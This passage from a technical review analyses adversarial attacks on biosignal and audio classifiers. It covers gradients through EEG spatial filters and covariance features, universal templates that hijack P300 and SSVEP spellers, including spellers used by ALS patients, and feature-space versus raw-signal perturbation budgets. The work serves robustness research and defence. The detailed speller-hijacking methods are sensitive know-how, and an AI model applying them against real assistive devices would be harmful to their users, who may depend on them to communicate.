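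Suppose a spatial filter on 64 electrodes has a weight of +1/8 on half of them and −1/8 on the other half. Independent noise of 1 µV RMS at each electrode mostly cancels in the sum. The output variance is 64 × (1/8)² = 1 µV², so the noise moves the output by about 1 µV. An attacker who knows the weights can add 1 µV where the weight is positive and subtract 1 µV where it is negative. All 64 contributions then have the same sign, and the output moves by 64 × 1/8 = 8 µV. The two perturbations have equal power at the electrodes, but the attacker's has 64 times as much power at the output, a difference of 18 dB.

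This is Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, with electrodes in place of pixels. The advantage over noise is at most the square root of the number of channels, so with 8 electrodes it would be at most 2.8. The pattern of signs also matters. Adding 1 µV to all 64 electrodes doesn't change the output, because the weights sum to zero.

Most systems use several filters, but far fewer filters than channels. With 16 filters on 64 channels, the voltages at any instant can change in 64 independent directions, but the output has only 16 numbers. The null space of W therefore has at least 48 dimensions, and changes within it have no effect on anything later in the pipeline. On average, at least three quarters of the power of independent noise lies in this null space and is lost.

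An attacker who follows the gradient loses much less of the perturbation to the null space of W. WᵀG has no component there, so an attack that starts from zero and takes plain gradient steps uses its whole L2 budget on directions that change the filter output. Steps that keep only the sign of the gradient can have a null-space component, but under a max-norm budget this doesn't weaken the attack. The null space offers some protection against noise, and perhaps against a perturbation made for different filters, but hardly any against an attacker who knows W.

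### Common spatial patterns

When people imagine moving a hand, certain rhythms weaken over the opposite side of the brain. Common spatial patterns (CSP) is the usual way to choose filters for detecting this. It looks for weights w that make the filter's output vary as much as possible in one class of trials, relative to the other:

$$\max_w \; \frac{w^{\top} R_1 w}{w^{\top} R_2 w}$$

R₁ and R₂ are the average covariance matrices of the two classes, which describe how much each channel varies and how the channels vary together. *CSP-Net* (2024), which builds such filters into neural networks, gives the solutions as eigenvectors of R₂⁻¹R₁. Those with the largest eigenvalues produce outputs with high variance for the first class relative to the second, and those with the smallest do the opposite. According to *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (2024), designers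 typically keep two to six filters and pass the logarithm of each output's variance to a linear classifier.

For one filter, the output is the row of samples s = wᵀX, and the log-variance feature, apart from a constant, is z = ln(wᵀXXᵀw), the log of the sum of the squared samples. The logarithm contributes a factor of one over that sum. The square contributes 2s at each instant, and the filter passes this back to each channel in proportion to its weight. Together:

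$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial X} = \frac{2\,w\,(w^{\top}X)}{w^{\top}XX^{\top}w}$$

In every channel, the gradient is the filter's output waveform scaled by that channel's weight. As with the log spectrum, the gradient points towards amplifying the existing output, and it grows as that output gets quieter.

This matters especially for CSP, which picks filters whose output is weak for one class. Suppose that each of the 64 electrodes above carries 10 µV of EEG, and that the filter's output is 10 µV for an imagined left-hand movement but only 1 µV for a right-hand one. To make a right-hand trial look like a left-hand one, an attacker has to add 9 µV to the output, in phase with the existing signal. If the perturbation is aligned across the electrodes, this takes about 1.1 µV at each, an SPR of 19 dB.

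The attacker can raise the output without knowing the trial. Because the variances of unrelated signals add, an unrelated waveform of 1.24 µV per electrode also raises the output to 10 µV. Lowering the output from 10 µV to 1 µV takes only 1.1 µV per electrode, but the attacker must know the trial, because the perturbation has to cancel the output sample by sample. A waveform prepared in advance can therefore easily raise a log-variance feature but cannot reliably lower it.

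A common variant removes this obstacle by dividing each filter's variance by the total over all filters before taking the logarithm, as in *Transfer Learning Enhanced Common Spatial Pattern Filtering for Brain Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2018). The gradient gains a second term, −2WᵀWX/tr(WXXᵀWᵀ), where tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Raising the variance of one filter now lowers the features of all the others.

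The designer computes the CSP filters from training data and then freezes them, so someone attacking a later trial treats w as a constant and doesn't need the derivative of an eigenvector. That derivative matters when software recomputes the filters during training. DeepCSP, a method from *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for analysis of EEG signals, BCI application* (2020), does this by applying CSP to the output of a network and training the network through it.

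### Whitening and xDAWN

The standard CSP procedure begins by whitening the data, which means mixing and rescaling the channels so that they are uncorrelated and have a variance of one. If the covariance matrix has eigenvectors V and eigenvalues λ, whitening projects the recording onto each eigenvector and divides by √λ. This amplifies directions in which the recording barely varies, with the gain rising from 0.1 where the EEG has a standard deviation of 10 µV to 10 where it has one of 0.1 µV. An attacker can therefore move the whitened signal as far with 0.1 µV in the weak direction as with 10 µV in the strong one. The backward pass multiplies by the transpose of the same matrix, which amplifies the gradient in the weak directions too.

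Whitening can cause problems after a common average reference. Subtracting the mean of all channels leaves no variance in the direction where they all rise and fall together, so whitening would have to divide by zero there. Some software safely drops this direction, but other software adds a small constant to the eigenvalues, which makes the gain there very large. An attacker who perturbs the signal before the average reference can't exploit this gain, because the subtraction removes any perturbation in that direction, but one who perturbs it between the two stages can.

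For detecting a brain response to an event, designers often use xDAWN filters instead of CSP. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, attacked a system with filters of this kind, which solve:

$$\max_U \; \frac{\mathrm{tr}(U\bar{X}_c\bar{X}_c^{\top}U^{\top})}{\mathrm{tr}(UX_{\text{all}}X_{\text{all}}^{\top}U^{\top})}$$

The matrix X̄_c is the average of all training trials in class c, and X_all is all the trials joined end to end. Averaging cancels activity unrelated to the event, so the numerator measures the power of the response and the denominator measures the total power. The solution favours directions with little background activity, much as whitening does. These filters are also constant by the time of an attack, and the gradient passes back through them as UᵀG.

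### Covariance matrices as features

Some classifiers use the covariance matrix of each trial, R = XXᵀ/(T−1) for T samples, as the feature itself. If H is the gradient of the loss with respect to R, written as a symmetric matrix, the gradient with respect to the recording is:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = \frac{2}{T-1}\,HX$$

At each instant, the gradient is a weighted mixture of the voltages at that instant. To a first approximation, then, the most efficient way to change a covariance feature under an L2 budget is to remix the channels slightly. The order of the samples does not matter, because shuffling the columns of X does not change R.

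Covariance matrices do not suit ordinary classifiers well. All their eigenvalues must be positive, so they occupy only part of the space of symmetric matrices, and distances measured along straight lines there can mislead. The usual remedy is a matrix logarithm, which keeps the eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue by its logarithm. Tangent-space features first whiten each trial's matrix using a reference matrix R_f, the geometric mean of the training matrices:

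$$S = \ln\!\big(R_f^{-1/2}\,R\,R_f^{-1/2}\big)$$

The classifier receives the entries on and above the diagonal of S, with the off-diagonal entries multiplied by √2 because each stands for two equal entries. In the backward pass, software undoes this packing, differentiates the logarithm, multiplies by R_f^(−1/2) on both sides and then applies the formula for ∂L/∂X above.

The logarithm is the hard step. Let A be the whitened matrix, with eigenvectors V and eigenvalues λᵢ, and let G now be the gradient with respect to ln A. A classical result, the Daleckii–Krein formula, gives:

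$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = V\big(K \circ (V^{\top} G V)\big)V^{\top}, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{\ln\lambda_i - \ln\lambda_j}{\lambda_i - \lambda_j}$$

The circle means entry-by-entry multiplication. Where the two eigenvalues are equal, including on the diagonal, the entry of K is 1/λᵢ, as *DeepKSPD* (2017) sets out for an image-recognition network. In *A Unified SPD Token Transformer Framework for EEG Classification*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2026) show that every entry of K lies between 1/λ_max and 1/λ_min, and they treat a λ_max/λ_min ratio of 100 as typical for 22-channel EEG.

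For eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the diagonal entries of K are 0.01 and 1, and the off-diagonal entry is 0.047. The gradient with respect to the matrix is therefore a hundred times larger in the weak direction. The gradient with respect to the recording is only ten times larger, because the last step multiplies by the signal, which is ten times smaller in that direction.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (Tapal and Bagley, 2026) provides some evidence about which changes to a signal alter these features. It tested login systems that identify people by the log-covariance of their EEG. The attacker had no access to the system's parameters and learned by trial and error which of eight kinds of change got a recording accepted under another person's name.

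Systems that used resting EEG were useless even before an attack, accepting 81% to 90% of other people's unmodified recordings. When the attacker added random noise, acceptance fell to zero. Tapal and Bagley suggest that natural variation between resting trials absorbs the noise, but then acceptance should have stayed high. The logarithm is a more likely explanation. Independent noise adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which changes the logarithms of the smallest eigenvalues most. This moves the features far, but not towards anyone's stored template.

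On resting EEG, the attacker did best by adding a fraction of one channel to another, which fits the formula for ∂L/∂X. On one of two datasets of responses to flashed images, however, noise worked best. Against the simplest classifier, this attacker never gained more than 5.1 percentage points over an unmodified recording. But it did not use the gradient of the real features, so its small gains are weak evidence about what a white-box attacker could do.

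### When two eigenvalues nearly coincide

A programmer using automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to each operation in turn, will probably compute the matrix logarithm by eigendecomposing the matrix, taking the logarithms of its eigenvalues and recombining the result. The gradient then depends on the derivative of the eigenvectors, which contains the factor 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ), where λᵢ and λⱼ are two of the eigenvalues. According to the documentation for PyTorch's standard eigendecomposition routine, *torch.linalg.eigh*, gradients computed from eigenvectors are finite only if all the eigenvalues differ, and are unstable if any two are close.

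If two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors within the plane they span gives another valid pair, so a tiny change in the matrix can rotate the eigenvectors by a large angle. The matrix logarithm doesn't change sharply with them, and its true gradient stays finite, but the software computes that gradient by subtracting one huge number from another.

Suppose two eigenvalues near 10 differ by 0.00001. Each of the two numbers is then about 230,000, and their difference should be 0.1. In single precision, representable numbers of that size are 1/64 apart, so rounding alone can change the difference by 10% or more. If the two eigenvalues round to the same value, the result is infinite or "not a number".

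Such pairs are easy to produce. The covariance matrix of a 64-channel trial with only 50 samples has at least 14 zero eigenvalues. If the front end adds a small constant to the diagonal to keep the logarithm finite, they all become equal to that constant.

Computing K directly avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues point out that the formula for K also loses accuracy when two eigenvalues are close, and recommend switching to a series expansion for those pairs. The expression 2/(λᵢ + λⱼ) works well for them, and double precision helps throughout. A stage that uses only the eigenvalues doesn't have this difficulty, because the derivative of a single eigenvalue involves no division by a difference between eigenvalues.

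Other remedies suit training better than attacks. *Multi-Granularity Canonical Appearance Pooling for Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2020) replaces infinite gradient values with zero so that training can continue. In *Backpropagation-Friendly Eigendecomposition*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2019) approximate 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) with 19 terms of an infinite series. The approximation is accurate for the eigenvalue ratios of about 0.85 that they usually saw in an image network, but at a ratio of 0.999 it gives only 2% of the true value.

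A network can learn well from a gradient with some parts missing, but in a robustness test the missing parts could weaken the attack and make the classifier look safer than it is. This would be gradient masking, in which the gradients are useless to the attacker even though adversarial inputs exist. Unlike the flat region under a clamp, the missing parts would show up in a finite-difference check if the test recording has eigenvalues close enough to trigger the problem.

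### Taking over a P300 speller

Zhang and colleagues passed a gradient back through nearly all of these stages. Their first target was a P300 speller, which lets a person type by looking at a grid of 36 characters. The rows and columns flash one at a time. When a flash includes the character the person is looking at, their brain produces a positive swing in voltage, called the P300, about 250 to 500 milliseconds later. The speller identifies which row and column evoke the P300 and types the character where they cross. A single response is hard to detect, so each row and column flashes up to 15 times, and typing one character can take 31.5 seconds.

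The recordings came from two people, with 64 channels sampled 240 times a second. The front end band-pass filters them to 0.1–40 Hz and scales each channel to zero mean and unit variance. It then computes 16 xDAWN outputs from the 600 milliseconds after each flash, followed by a covariance matrix and tangent-space features. A logistic regression classifies whether the flash evoked a P300. This design won a public competition in 2015. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it in TensorFlow, a deep-learning library, so that they could compute gradients from the classifier's output back to the 64 channels.

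An ordinary covariance matrix would be a poor feature here, because it ignores the order of the samples and a P300 is defined by its timing. The speller therefore stacks the filtered trial X̃ = UX under a matrix Z, which holds the filtered average responses of the two classes, and computes the covariance of the stack. The new entries measure how closely the trial follows each average response over time. If H₂₁ and H₂₂ are the lower blocks of the gradient with respect to this larger matrix, the gradient that reaches the filtered trial is:

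$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{X}} = 2\,(H_{21}Z + H_{22}\tilde{X})$$

The second term depends on the trial's own waveform, as before. The first term is a mixture of the average responses, which are the same for every trial. This shared term may be why a single perturbation could work on many trials, as the attack required.

The attack needed such a universal perturbation because a real-time attacker cannot wait for a trial to end before computing a change to its beginning. Wu (2021), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, describes this as a serious limitation of the group's earlier attacks on EEG neural networks. A waveform prepared from training data avoids this limitation because the attacker can add it as soon as the flash begins.

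To build this template, Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss for the label "P300 present" on every training trial without a P300. They scaled the gradients to the same norm and summed them. (The template has to lower that loss to make the speller detect a P300, so the published formula seems to lack a minus sign.) They then filtered the sum to 0.1–15 Hz, kept the first 350 milliseconds and scaled each channel to an L2 norm of 0.5. Unlike PGD, the method takes no repeated steps. It would be exact only if the whole pipeline were linear, but they remark that it worked surprisingly well anyway.

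They describe adding perturbations to raw EEG, but the reported SPRs imply that the template is added after the band-pass filter and the scaling, and before the xDAWN filters. A norm of 0.5 spread over 84 samples is about 0.055 per sample. For a channel scaled to unit variance, that gives an SPR of 25 dB, which is close to the reported values. For unscaled EEG of around 10 µV, the SPR would be about 45 dB.

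The attack passes through the spatial and covariance stages but not the temporal ones. An attacker with access to the signal before the temporal stages could probably get a similar effect by rescaling the template for each channel, since the template's frequencies lie inside the pass band. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing this.

To type a chosen character, the attacker adds the template whenever that character's row or column flashes. The template also overlaps the next flash, but there it starts at the wrong moment and has little effect. The next table gives the results, averaged over all 36 possible target characters. The noise had the same frequency band, duration and energy as the template.

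| Person | Flashes per row or column | Correct, no attack | Correct, with noise | Correct, under attack | Attacker's character typed | SPR while the template is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 64% | 65% | 7.2% | 82.5% | 20.8 dB |
| A | 10 | 85% | 84% | 4.9% | 90.0% | 21.0 dB |
| A | 15 | 91% | 92% | 4.0% | 95.0% | 21.0 dB |
| B | 5 | 79% | 79% | 10.7% | 71.3% | 25.2 dB |
| B | 10 | 91% | 89% | 6.1% | 86.0% | 25.5 dB |
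| B | 15 | 93% | 91% | 4.9% | 90.7% | 25.6 dB |

With 15 flashes, the attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time for both people, while equally strong noise had almost no effect. Much of the users' remaining accuracy was coincidence, since the attacker's chosen character matches the user's in one case out of 36. Repeating the flashes makes the speller more reliable for the user, but it also helps the attacker, who can add the template at each repetition.

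The results varied far more among eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that can leave patients with no other way to communicate. While the template was on, the SPR was 22 to 23 dB, between the values for persons A and B. For four of the patients, the attack produced the attacker's character in 74% to 100% of cases. For another, it did so in only 3%, and that patient could still spell 98% of characters correctly.

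These recordings had eight channels instead of 64, which limits how much an attacker can gain by aligning the electrodes. That may explain part of the difference, but the patients, equipment and amount of training data also differed. The number of channels doesn't explain any of the variation within the group of eight.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the patients' templates on a simpler speller that passes the xDAWN outputs straight to a logistic regression, with no covariance matrix or logarithm. The attacker's average success across the eight patients fell from 55% to 38%, so a good part of the attack did not depend on the covariance stages. But templates made for one patient hardly worked on another, and the attack quickly weakened if the template started late.

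### A speller that refits its filters for every trial

The second target was a speller based on steady-state visual evoked potentials (SSVEPs). Its 40 characters flicker at once, each at its own frequency between 8 and 15.8 Hz, and the brain's visual areas respond at the frequency of the character the person is watching. The speller uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to identify that frequency from 1.25 seconds of nine-channel EEG, filtered to 7–90 Hz.

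For each candidate frequency f, the speller builds a reference matrix Y with a sine and a cosine at f and at each multiple up to 5f. CCA finds the weighted sum of the EEG channels and the weighted sum of the reference waves that correlate most strongly with each other. The square of that correlation is the largest eigenvalue of:

$$S = (XX^{\top})^{-1}\,XY^{\top}\,(YY^{\top})^{-1}\,YX^{\top}$$

The speller types the character whose frequency gives the highest correlation. The channel weights are a spatial filter, but unlike CSP or xDAWN filters, they change with every trial, so the attacker cannot treat them as constants and needs the derivative of the largest eigenvalue.

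Zhang and colleagues considered this difficult because S is not symmetric, so they used the trace of S instead, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. None of the nine eigenvalues is negative, and the largest is at least their average, so the trace divided by nine is a lower bound on the squared correlation. Raising the trace raises this bound, and computing it takes only matrix products and inverses.

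The gradient of the trace also shows what the attack does. Let Q_Y be the matrix that projects a waveform onto the reference waves, and Q_X the one that projects it onto the waveforms the EEG channels can already form between them. Then:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{tr}(S)}{\partial X} = 2\,(XX^{\top})^{-1}\,X\,Q_Y\,(I - Q_X)$$

The product XQ_Y is the part of the EEG that already oscillates at the target frequency and its multiples. The last factor removes whatever can be written as a linear combination of the channels, and the inverse at the front gives more weight to directions with little variance, much as whitening does.

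A drawback of the bound is that the attack can put effort into changing the eight smaller eigenvalues, which the speller ignores. The bound was also avoidable. If XXᵀ = BBᵀ, where B is a triangular matrix that standard routines compute, then S has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix B⁻¹XQ_YXᵀB⁻ᵀ. According to PyTorch's documentation, gradients of the eigenvalues alone are always numerically stable for symmetric matrices. An attacker today could target the largest eigenvalue directly, so the published results probably understate what an attack can achieve.

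The band-pass filter also became part of the optimisation. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust the perturbation δ directly, but a free waveform r, with δ = filt(r), where filt keeps only the frequencies from 7 to 90 Hz. They minimised:

$$-\sum_{X} \mathrm{tr}\,S\big(X + \mathrm{filt}(r),\,Y\big) + \alpha\,\lVert \mathrm{filt}(r)\rVert_F$$

The last term penalises the size of the perturbation. The gradient passes back through the filter to r, so each step improves the filtered template. The P300 template was made differently, by computing the gradient first and then filtering it, which discards everything outside the band. The SSVEP template contains almost nothing that the speller's own filter would remove, so it should survive if an attacker adds it before that filter.

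Zhang and colleagues studied eight of the 35 people in the dataset, those for whom the speller worked best. For each of them, they built 40 templates, one per character, from 40 trials and tested the templates on 200 others. They stopped each optimisation when the signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) fell to about 25 dB.

For six of the eight, the attacker could produce any chosen character with a success rate of 70% to 100%, and for three of those the average was 100%. Gaussian noise at 25 dB was almost harmless, but a pure tone at a randomly chosen flicker frequency cut one person's accuracy from 80% to 48%. Part of the attack's power therefore comes from putting energy at a frequency the speller detects. With the same energy, the templates were far more effective, cutting that person's accuracy to 3% and making the speller type the attacker's character every time.

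The attack was less successful on the other two people, numbers 3 and 25 in the dataset. It succeeded 58% of the time on person 3 and 17% of the time on person 25, who still typed 78% of characters correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to individual differences. Person 25's template was also slightly fainter than the others, at 26.7 dB.

A further experiment in their supplement makes it doubtful that these two people's brain signals protected them. Zhang and colleagues applied the same templates to a speller that uses filter-bank CCA, which runs CCA on several frequency bands and combines the results. The attacker succeeded 92% of the time with person 3, 90% with person 25, and at least that often with the other six. The templates worked better on this speller than on the pipeline they were made for, so the resistance depended on the front end as well as the person. One possible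 reason is that some of the bands exclude the strong low-frequency EEG, which makes a faint perturbation stand out more.

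## Should the perturbation be bounded in the raw signal or in the features?

An attacker who can pass gradients back to the raw signal can also bound the perturbation there. Many published attacks bound it in the features instead, because the classifier's gradient already reaches them. These attacks test robustness to changes in the features rather than in the raw signal.

Bounding the perturbation by ε in the raw signal tests whether any recording within ε of the original makes the whole pipeline fail. The classifier then receives only features that some such recording produces. Bounding it by r in the features tests whether the classifier's answer holds for everything within r of the original features, including features that no recording could produce. An attacker who has found a damaging change in the features generally has no direct way to construct an object with those features, which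 *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls the inverse feature-mapping problem.

### Spectrograms that match no waveform

A tiny STFT shows how this happens. Three samples, x₀, x₁ and x₂, are cut into two untapered frames, (x₀, x₁) and (x₁, x₂). The Fourier transform of a two-sample frame is its sum and its difference, so three samples become four features. Suppose an attacker adds 2 to the sum of the first frame and leaves the other three features alone. The first frame's features now imply that x₀ and x₁ have each risen by 1, but the second frame's imply that x₁ has not changed, so no waveform can produce all four features.

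The standard inverse STFT resolves the conflict by averaging, so x₀ rises by 1 and x₁ by 0.5. The features recomputed from that waveform change by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, whereas the attacker wanted changes of 2, 0, 0 and 0. A quarter of the perturbation's energy is lost, and some of the rest has moved into features that the attacker had left unchanged.

In *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio*, Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak (2021) call an array of STFT values consistent if it is the STFT of some signal. They measure redundancy as the number of frequency channels divided by the hop between frames. If the redundancy is above one, consistent arrays fill only part of the space of all arrays. For a signal of L samples, that part has L dimensions, as *Consistent ICA* (2020) explains, and inversion discards whatever lies outside it.

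The STFT that Prinz and Flexer used has a redundancy of four. If someone adds random noise to such an STFT, inversion removes three quarters of the noise's energy on average. A perturbation that follows the classifier's gradient in feature space also need not be consistent, meaning that it need not be the STFT of any signal, so inversion can remove part of it too. An attack on the raw signal avoids this problem because the backward pass through the STFT removes the inconsistent part of the gradient.

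An attacker who alters only the magnitudes also needs a phase to reconstruct a waveform, and usually finds one with the Griffin-Lim algorithm. The algorithm combines the target magnitudes with a guessed phase, inverts the result and recomputes the STFT. The new STFT is consistent but has the wrong magnitudes, so the algorithm keeps its phase, restores the target magnitudes and repeats. If no waveform has the target magnitudes, the algorithm can only approximate them.

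Bounding the perturbation in the STFT does not have to cause this problem. *Enkidu* (2025) protects people's voices against deepfakes by adding a short repeating pattern to the complex STFT of their speech. It limits the size of the pattern in the STFT but inverts the STFT during optimisation as well as in use, so the optimiser evaluates only changes that a waveform can contain.

### Small in one space, large in the other

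Even among consistent features, a small gap between features does not guarantee a small gap between signals. *Gabor phase retrieval is severely ill-posed* (Alaifari and Grohs, 2018) compares the sum and the difference of the same two smooth pulses. With the pulses a distance a either side of the centre, the gap between the two magnitude spectrograms shrinks roughly as e^(−πa²/2) as a grows, but the gap between the signals does not shrink. Changing one signal into the other takes a perturbation with about twice the power of the signal, an SPR of −3 dB.

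For the STFT that Alaifari and Grohs study, magnitudes determine a signal up to an overall sign. An attacker who wants exactly the second spectrogram therefore cannot get it with a smaller change to the signal. In a feature-space test, the same change would be negligible.

In quiet parts of a log spectrogram, a tiny change to the waveform can change a feature greatly. Normalising each recording by its own mean and standard deviation also amplifies faint noise in a nearly flat recording, because it divides by a standard deviation close to zero. The same normalisation hides any constant added to the recording, however large, because it subtracts the mean.

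The choice of budget can determine whether an attack succeeds, even when every candidate is real audio. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) perturbed the internal features of a speech network by up to 10% of their norm, then generated audio from them with a vocoder, a network that turns such features into sound. They optimised the attack against the public Whisper-small and tested it on versions trained to resist waveform perturbations. On one of these versions, the word error rate was 5.72% on clean speech, 8.69% under ordinary PGD on the waveform, and 71.26% under the vocoder attack.

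A vocoder regenerates the entire waveform, so the new samples can be far from the originals even when the features have barely changed. The 71.26% should be compared with the result for speech passed through the vocoder without a perturbation, since resynthesis itself may cause errors. Even so, a defence that works against small changes to the waveform need not work against an attacker who can resynthesise speech.

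### Impossible inputs at the Large Hadron Collider

A CERN study published in April 2026 measured how much it matters whether the perturbation budget applies to the raw signal or to the features. The Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber. A crystal works only within a narrow range of angles, so operators rotate it while two monitors record particle losses, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. At the right angle, losses fall near the crystal and peak sharply at the absorber. A convolutional network classifies each sliding window of the two recordings by whether the crystal is channelling particles, trapping them only weakly, or doing neither.

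Nobody is trying to sabotage this classifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* uses attacks to search for the worst noise that the monitors might plausibly record. Electronic noise affects each monitor separately, while fluctuations in the beam affect both. For monitor c at time t, the allowed perturbation is:

$$\delta_{t,c} = \sigma_c\,(0.10\,u_t + 0.02\,v_{t,c}), \qquad |u_t| \le 1,\; |v_{t,c}| \le 1$$

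Here σ_c is the monitor's standard deviation within the window. The term u is common to both monitors and v is not.

The front end first z-normalises each channel by subtracting its mean over the window and dividing by its standard deviation. It then adds zeros on the left until the window is 630 samples long.

The researchers prove that any ball around a normalised window contains inputs that the front end can never produce. Z-normalisation gives a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1. Changing one unpadded sample of a normalised window, by however small an amount, moves the mean away from 0, so no recording could have produced the result. Nearly every point in the ball is impossible, because fixing the mean and the standard deviation removes two dimensions from each channel.

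The feature-space ball also excludes some possible inputs. Suppose the noise lowers a window's standard deviation by 5%. A peak that was five standard deviations high is now 5.26 high, even if the noise did not change the peak. The noise limits allow at most 0.12 standard deviations per sample, so a ball with that radius would exclude this increase of 0.26.

The proof does not show that any of this affects measured robustness. An impossible window becomes a possible one after a small shift and rescaling, and the misclassification might survive. To find out, the researchers attacked through their differentiable layer, or wrapper, which contains the noise model, the normalisation and the padding. The attack adjusts u and v, and gradients pass back through the normalisation. If g is the gradient with respect to the normalised channel z, σ is the root-mean-square deviation and bars denote averages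 over the window, the gradient with respect to the signal is:

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(g - \bar{g} - z\,\overline{gz}\big)$$

The second term removes any change that would add a constant offset to the whole window, and the third removes any change that would rescale it. Normalisation would undo both changes. Padded samples receive no perturbation.

The researchers ran PGD from two open-source libraries, Foolbox and ART, on 296 test windows. Without noise, the network classified 93.9% of these windows correctly. The researchers recorded the robust accuracy that each library reported, then rebuilt every candidate as a signal, ran it through the deployed pipeline and measured robust accuracy again.

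| Attack | Library | Robust accuracy reported | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wrapper | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Full wrapper | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Mean and standard deviation frozen at their original values | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Padding open to change | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Naive attack on the normalised window | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |
| Naive attack, with padding restored and window renormalised | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |

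The naive attack perturbs the normalised window directly, with one radius for every sample. Foolbox counted 28 of the 296 windows as robust against it, but after checking, the count rose to 227. The first count therefore greatly understated the classifier's robustness to this attack.

Checking the candidates afterwards does not fully correct the test. When the attack could alter the padding, the figure after checking was 0.919, well above the 0.838 that the same library gave with the full wrapper. The attack had been changing samples that are always zero in practice, so it missed real failures. A feature-space attack can therefore make a model look weaker than it is, and discarding the impossible candidates may then make it look too strong.

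The naive attacks' checked figures, 0.767 and 0.669, are both below the wrapper's 0.794, probably because the check covered only the padding and the size limit for each channel. The naive attacks could satisfy both while perturbing the two monitors independently, which the noise model mostly forbids. If that is the reason, the lower figures describe a wider range of noise and do not show that the wrapper missed anything.

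The wrapper also allowed training against realistic noise. The researchers continued training the network on PGD examples generated during training. Robust accuracy rose from 0.794 to 0.862 at the main budget, from 0.872 to 0.919 at half that budget, and from 0.392 to 0.578 at double. Accuracy without noise also rose slightly, from 0.939 to 0.943, perhaps because the training set was small and the perturbed windows served as extra data. Both training and testing used PGD, so the improvement might be smaller against a different attack. In 2015, Kereliuk and colleagues had similarly trained new music classifiers with their spectrogram attack and found no gain in resilience against it.

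Overlap matters here, as it does for spectrograms, because each sample appears in many successive windows and perturbations computed separately for each window may conflict. The researchers therefore also optimised a single perturbation of a whole scan, targeting sixteen consecutive windows. In the one scan they tried, it changed the network's output from channelling to weak trapping throughout the targeted stretch.

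### From altered spectrograms to altered audio

Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) had earlier examined this question for audio in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, asking whether an attack on spectrograms still works after the spectrograms are converted back to sound. They trained one network to recognise music genres from spectrograms and another from waveforms. Repeated small FGSM steps on the spectrograms cut the first network's accuracy from about 82% to 12% with mel features, and from 76% to 12% with the plain STFT.

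They then rebuilt audio from the altered STFTs, using the original phase, and gave it to the waveform network, which had not been used to compute the perturbation. The network's accuracy fell from about 78% to 28% for single-step FGSM and to 33% for the iterative version, so the perturbation transferred across both representations and networks.

The result is weaker than it looks. The SPR was 14.6 dB for single-step FGSM and 20.2 dB for the iterative version, and the four listeners, on average, heard a difference in all the pairs. Koerich and colleagues did not compare the attack with random noise of the same power, which might have done some of the damage by itself. They also did not report whether the spectrogram network still failed when the spectrogram was recomputed from the new audio, as it would be in a real pipeline. They abandoned the waveform test for mel spectrograms because rebuilding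 even an unaltered clip left an error only 8.7 dB below the music.

*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari et al., 2021) compared attacks at several points in speaker-identification systems. One of these systems, VGGVox, keeps both halves of each frame's Fourier transform, and for any real sound the second half mirrors the first. FGSM and PGD attacks on the spectrogram change the halves independently, which breaks this symmetry, and Travers and colleagues detected every such attack with one line of code. Attacks on the waveform preserve the symmetry, so they pass the check automatically. An attacker who knows about the check can also evade it in the spectrogram, but this takes a larger perturbation and more computation, and the attacker would still face the constraints from overlapping frames.

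They also tried an attack that limited the max-norm of the change to the waveform and penalized the resulting change in the spectrogram. Where speaker identification accuracy had fallen to 40%, the penalty halved the change in the spectrogram and increased the change in the waveform by only 25%. This worked only for faint perturbations. With louder ones, the penalty eventually made both changes larger.

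Travers and colleagues computed perturbations on SincNet, which takes the waveform directly and learns its own filters, and then tested them on VGGVox. Single-step FGSM could reduce VGGVox's accuracy from 93% to 0%, but the best of these transferred attacks needed 10 to 100 times as large a perturbation as an attack that differentiated through VGGVox's own front end.

### Brain maps and spectrogram images

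EEG researchers have used feature-space attacks for similar reasons. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attacked networks that detect epileptic seizures from brain electrical activity maps, which show the strength of a rhythm across the scalp. Their front end extracts four rhythms from each second of 22-channel EEG and averages the spectral magnitude of each rhythm at each electrode. It then interpolates each rhythm's 22 values to a map of 22 by 22 pixels.

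Yu and colleagues seem to have been mistaken in considering this conversion non-differentiable. The wavelet and Fourier transforms are linear, the interpolation is linear in the electrode values, and a magnitude has a derivative everywhere except at zero. They could have passed gradients back to the EEG, but instead they computed a perturbation on the map, read off its values at the electrodes and adjusted the EEG's spectrum to match approximately. A map has 484 pixels but depends on only 22 numbers, so most changes to its pixels could not come from any EEG.

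Against one network, the best version of this attack changed 59% of the predictions. A variant that searched directly over the electrodes' rhythm strengths, where every change is one an EEG could have, changed 80% and distorted the maps less. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to what is lost in going from map to electrodes, though the two methods also search differently.

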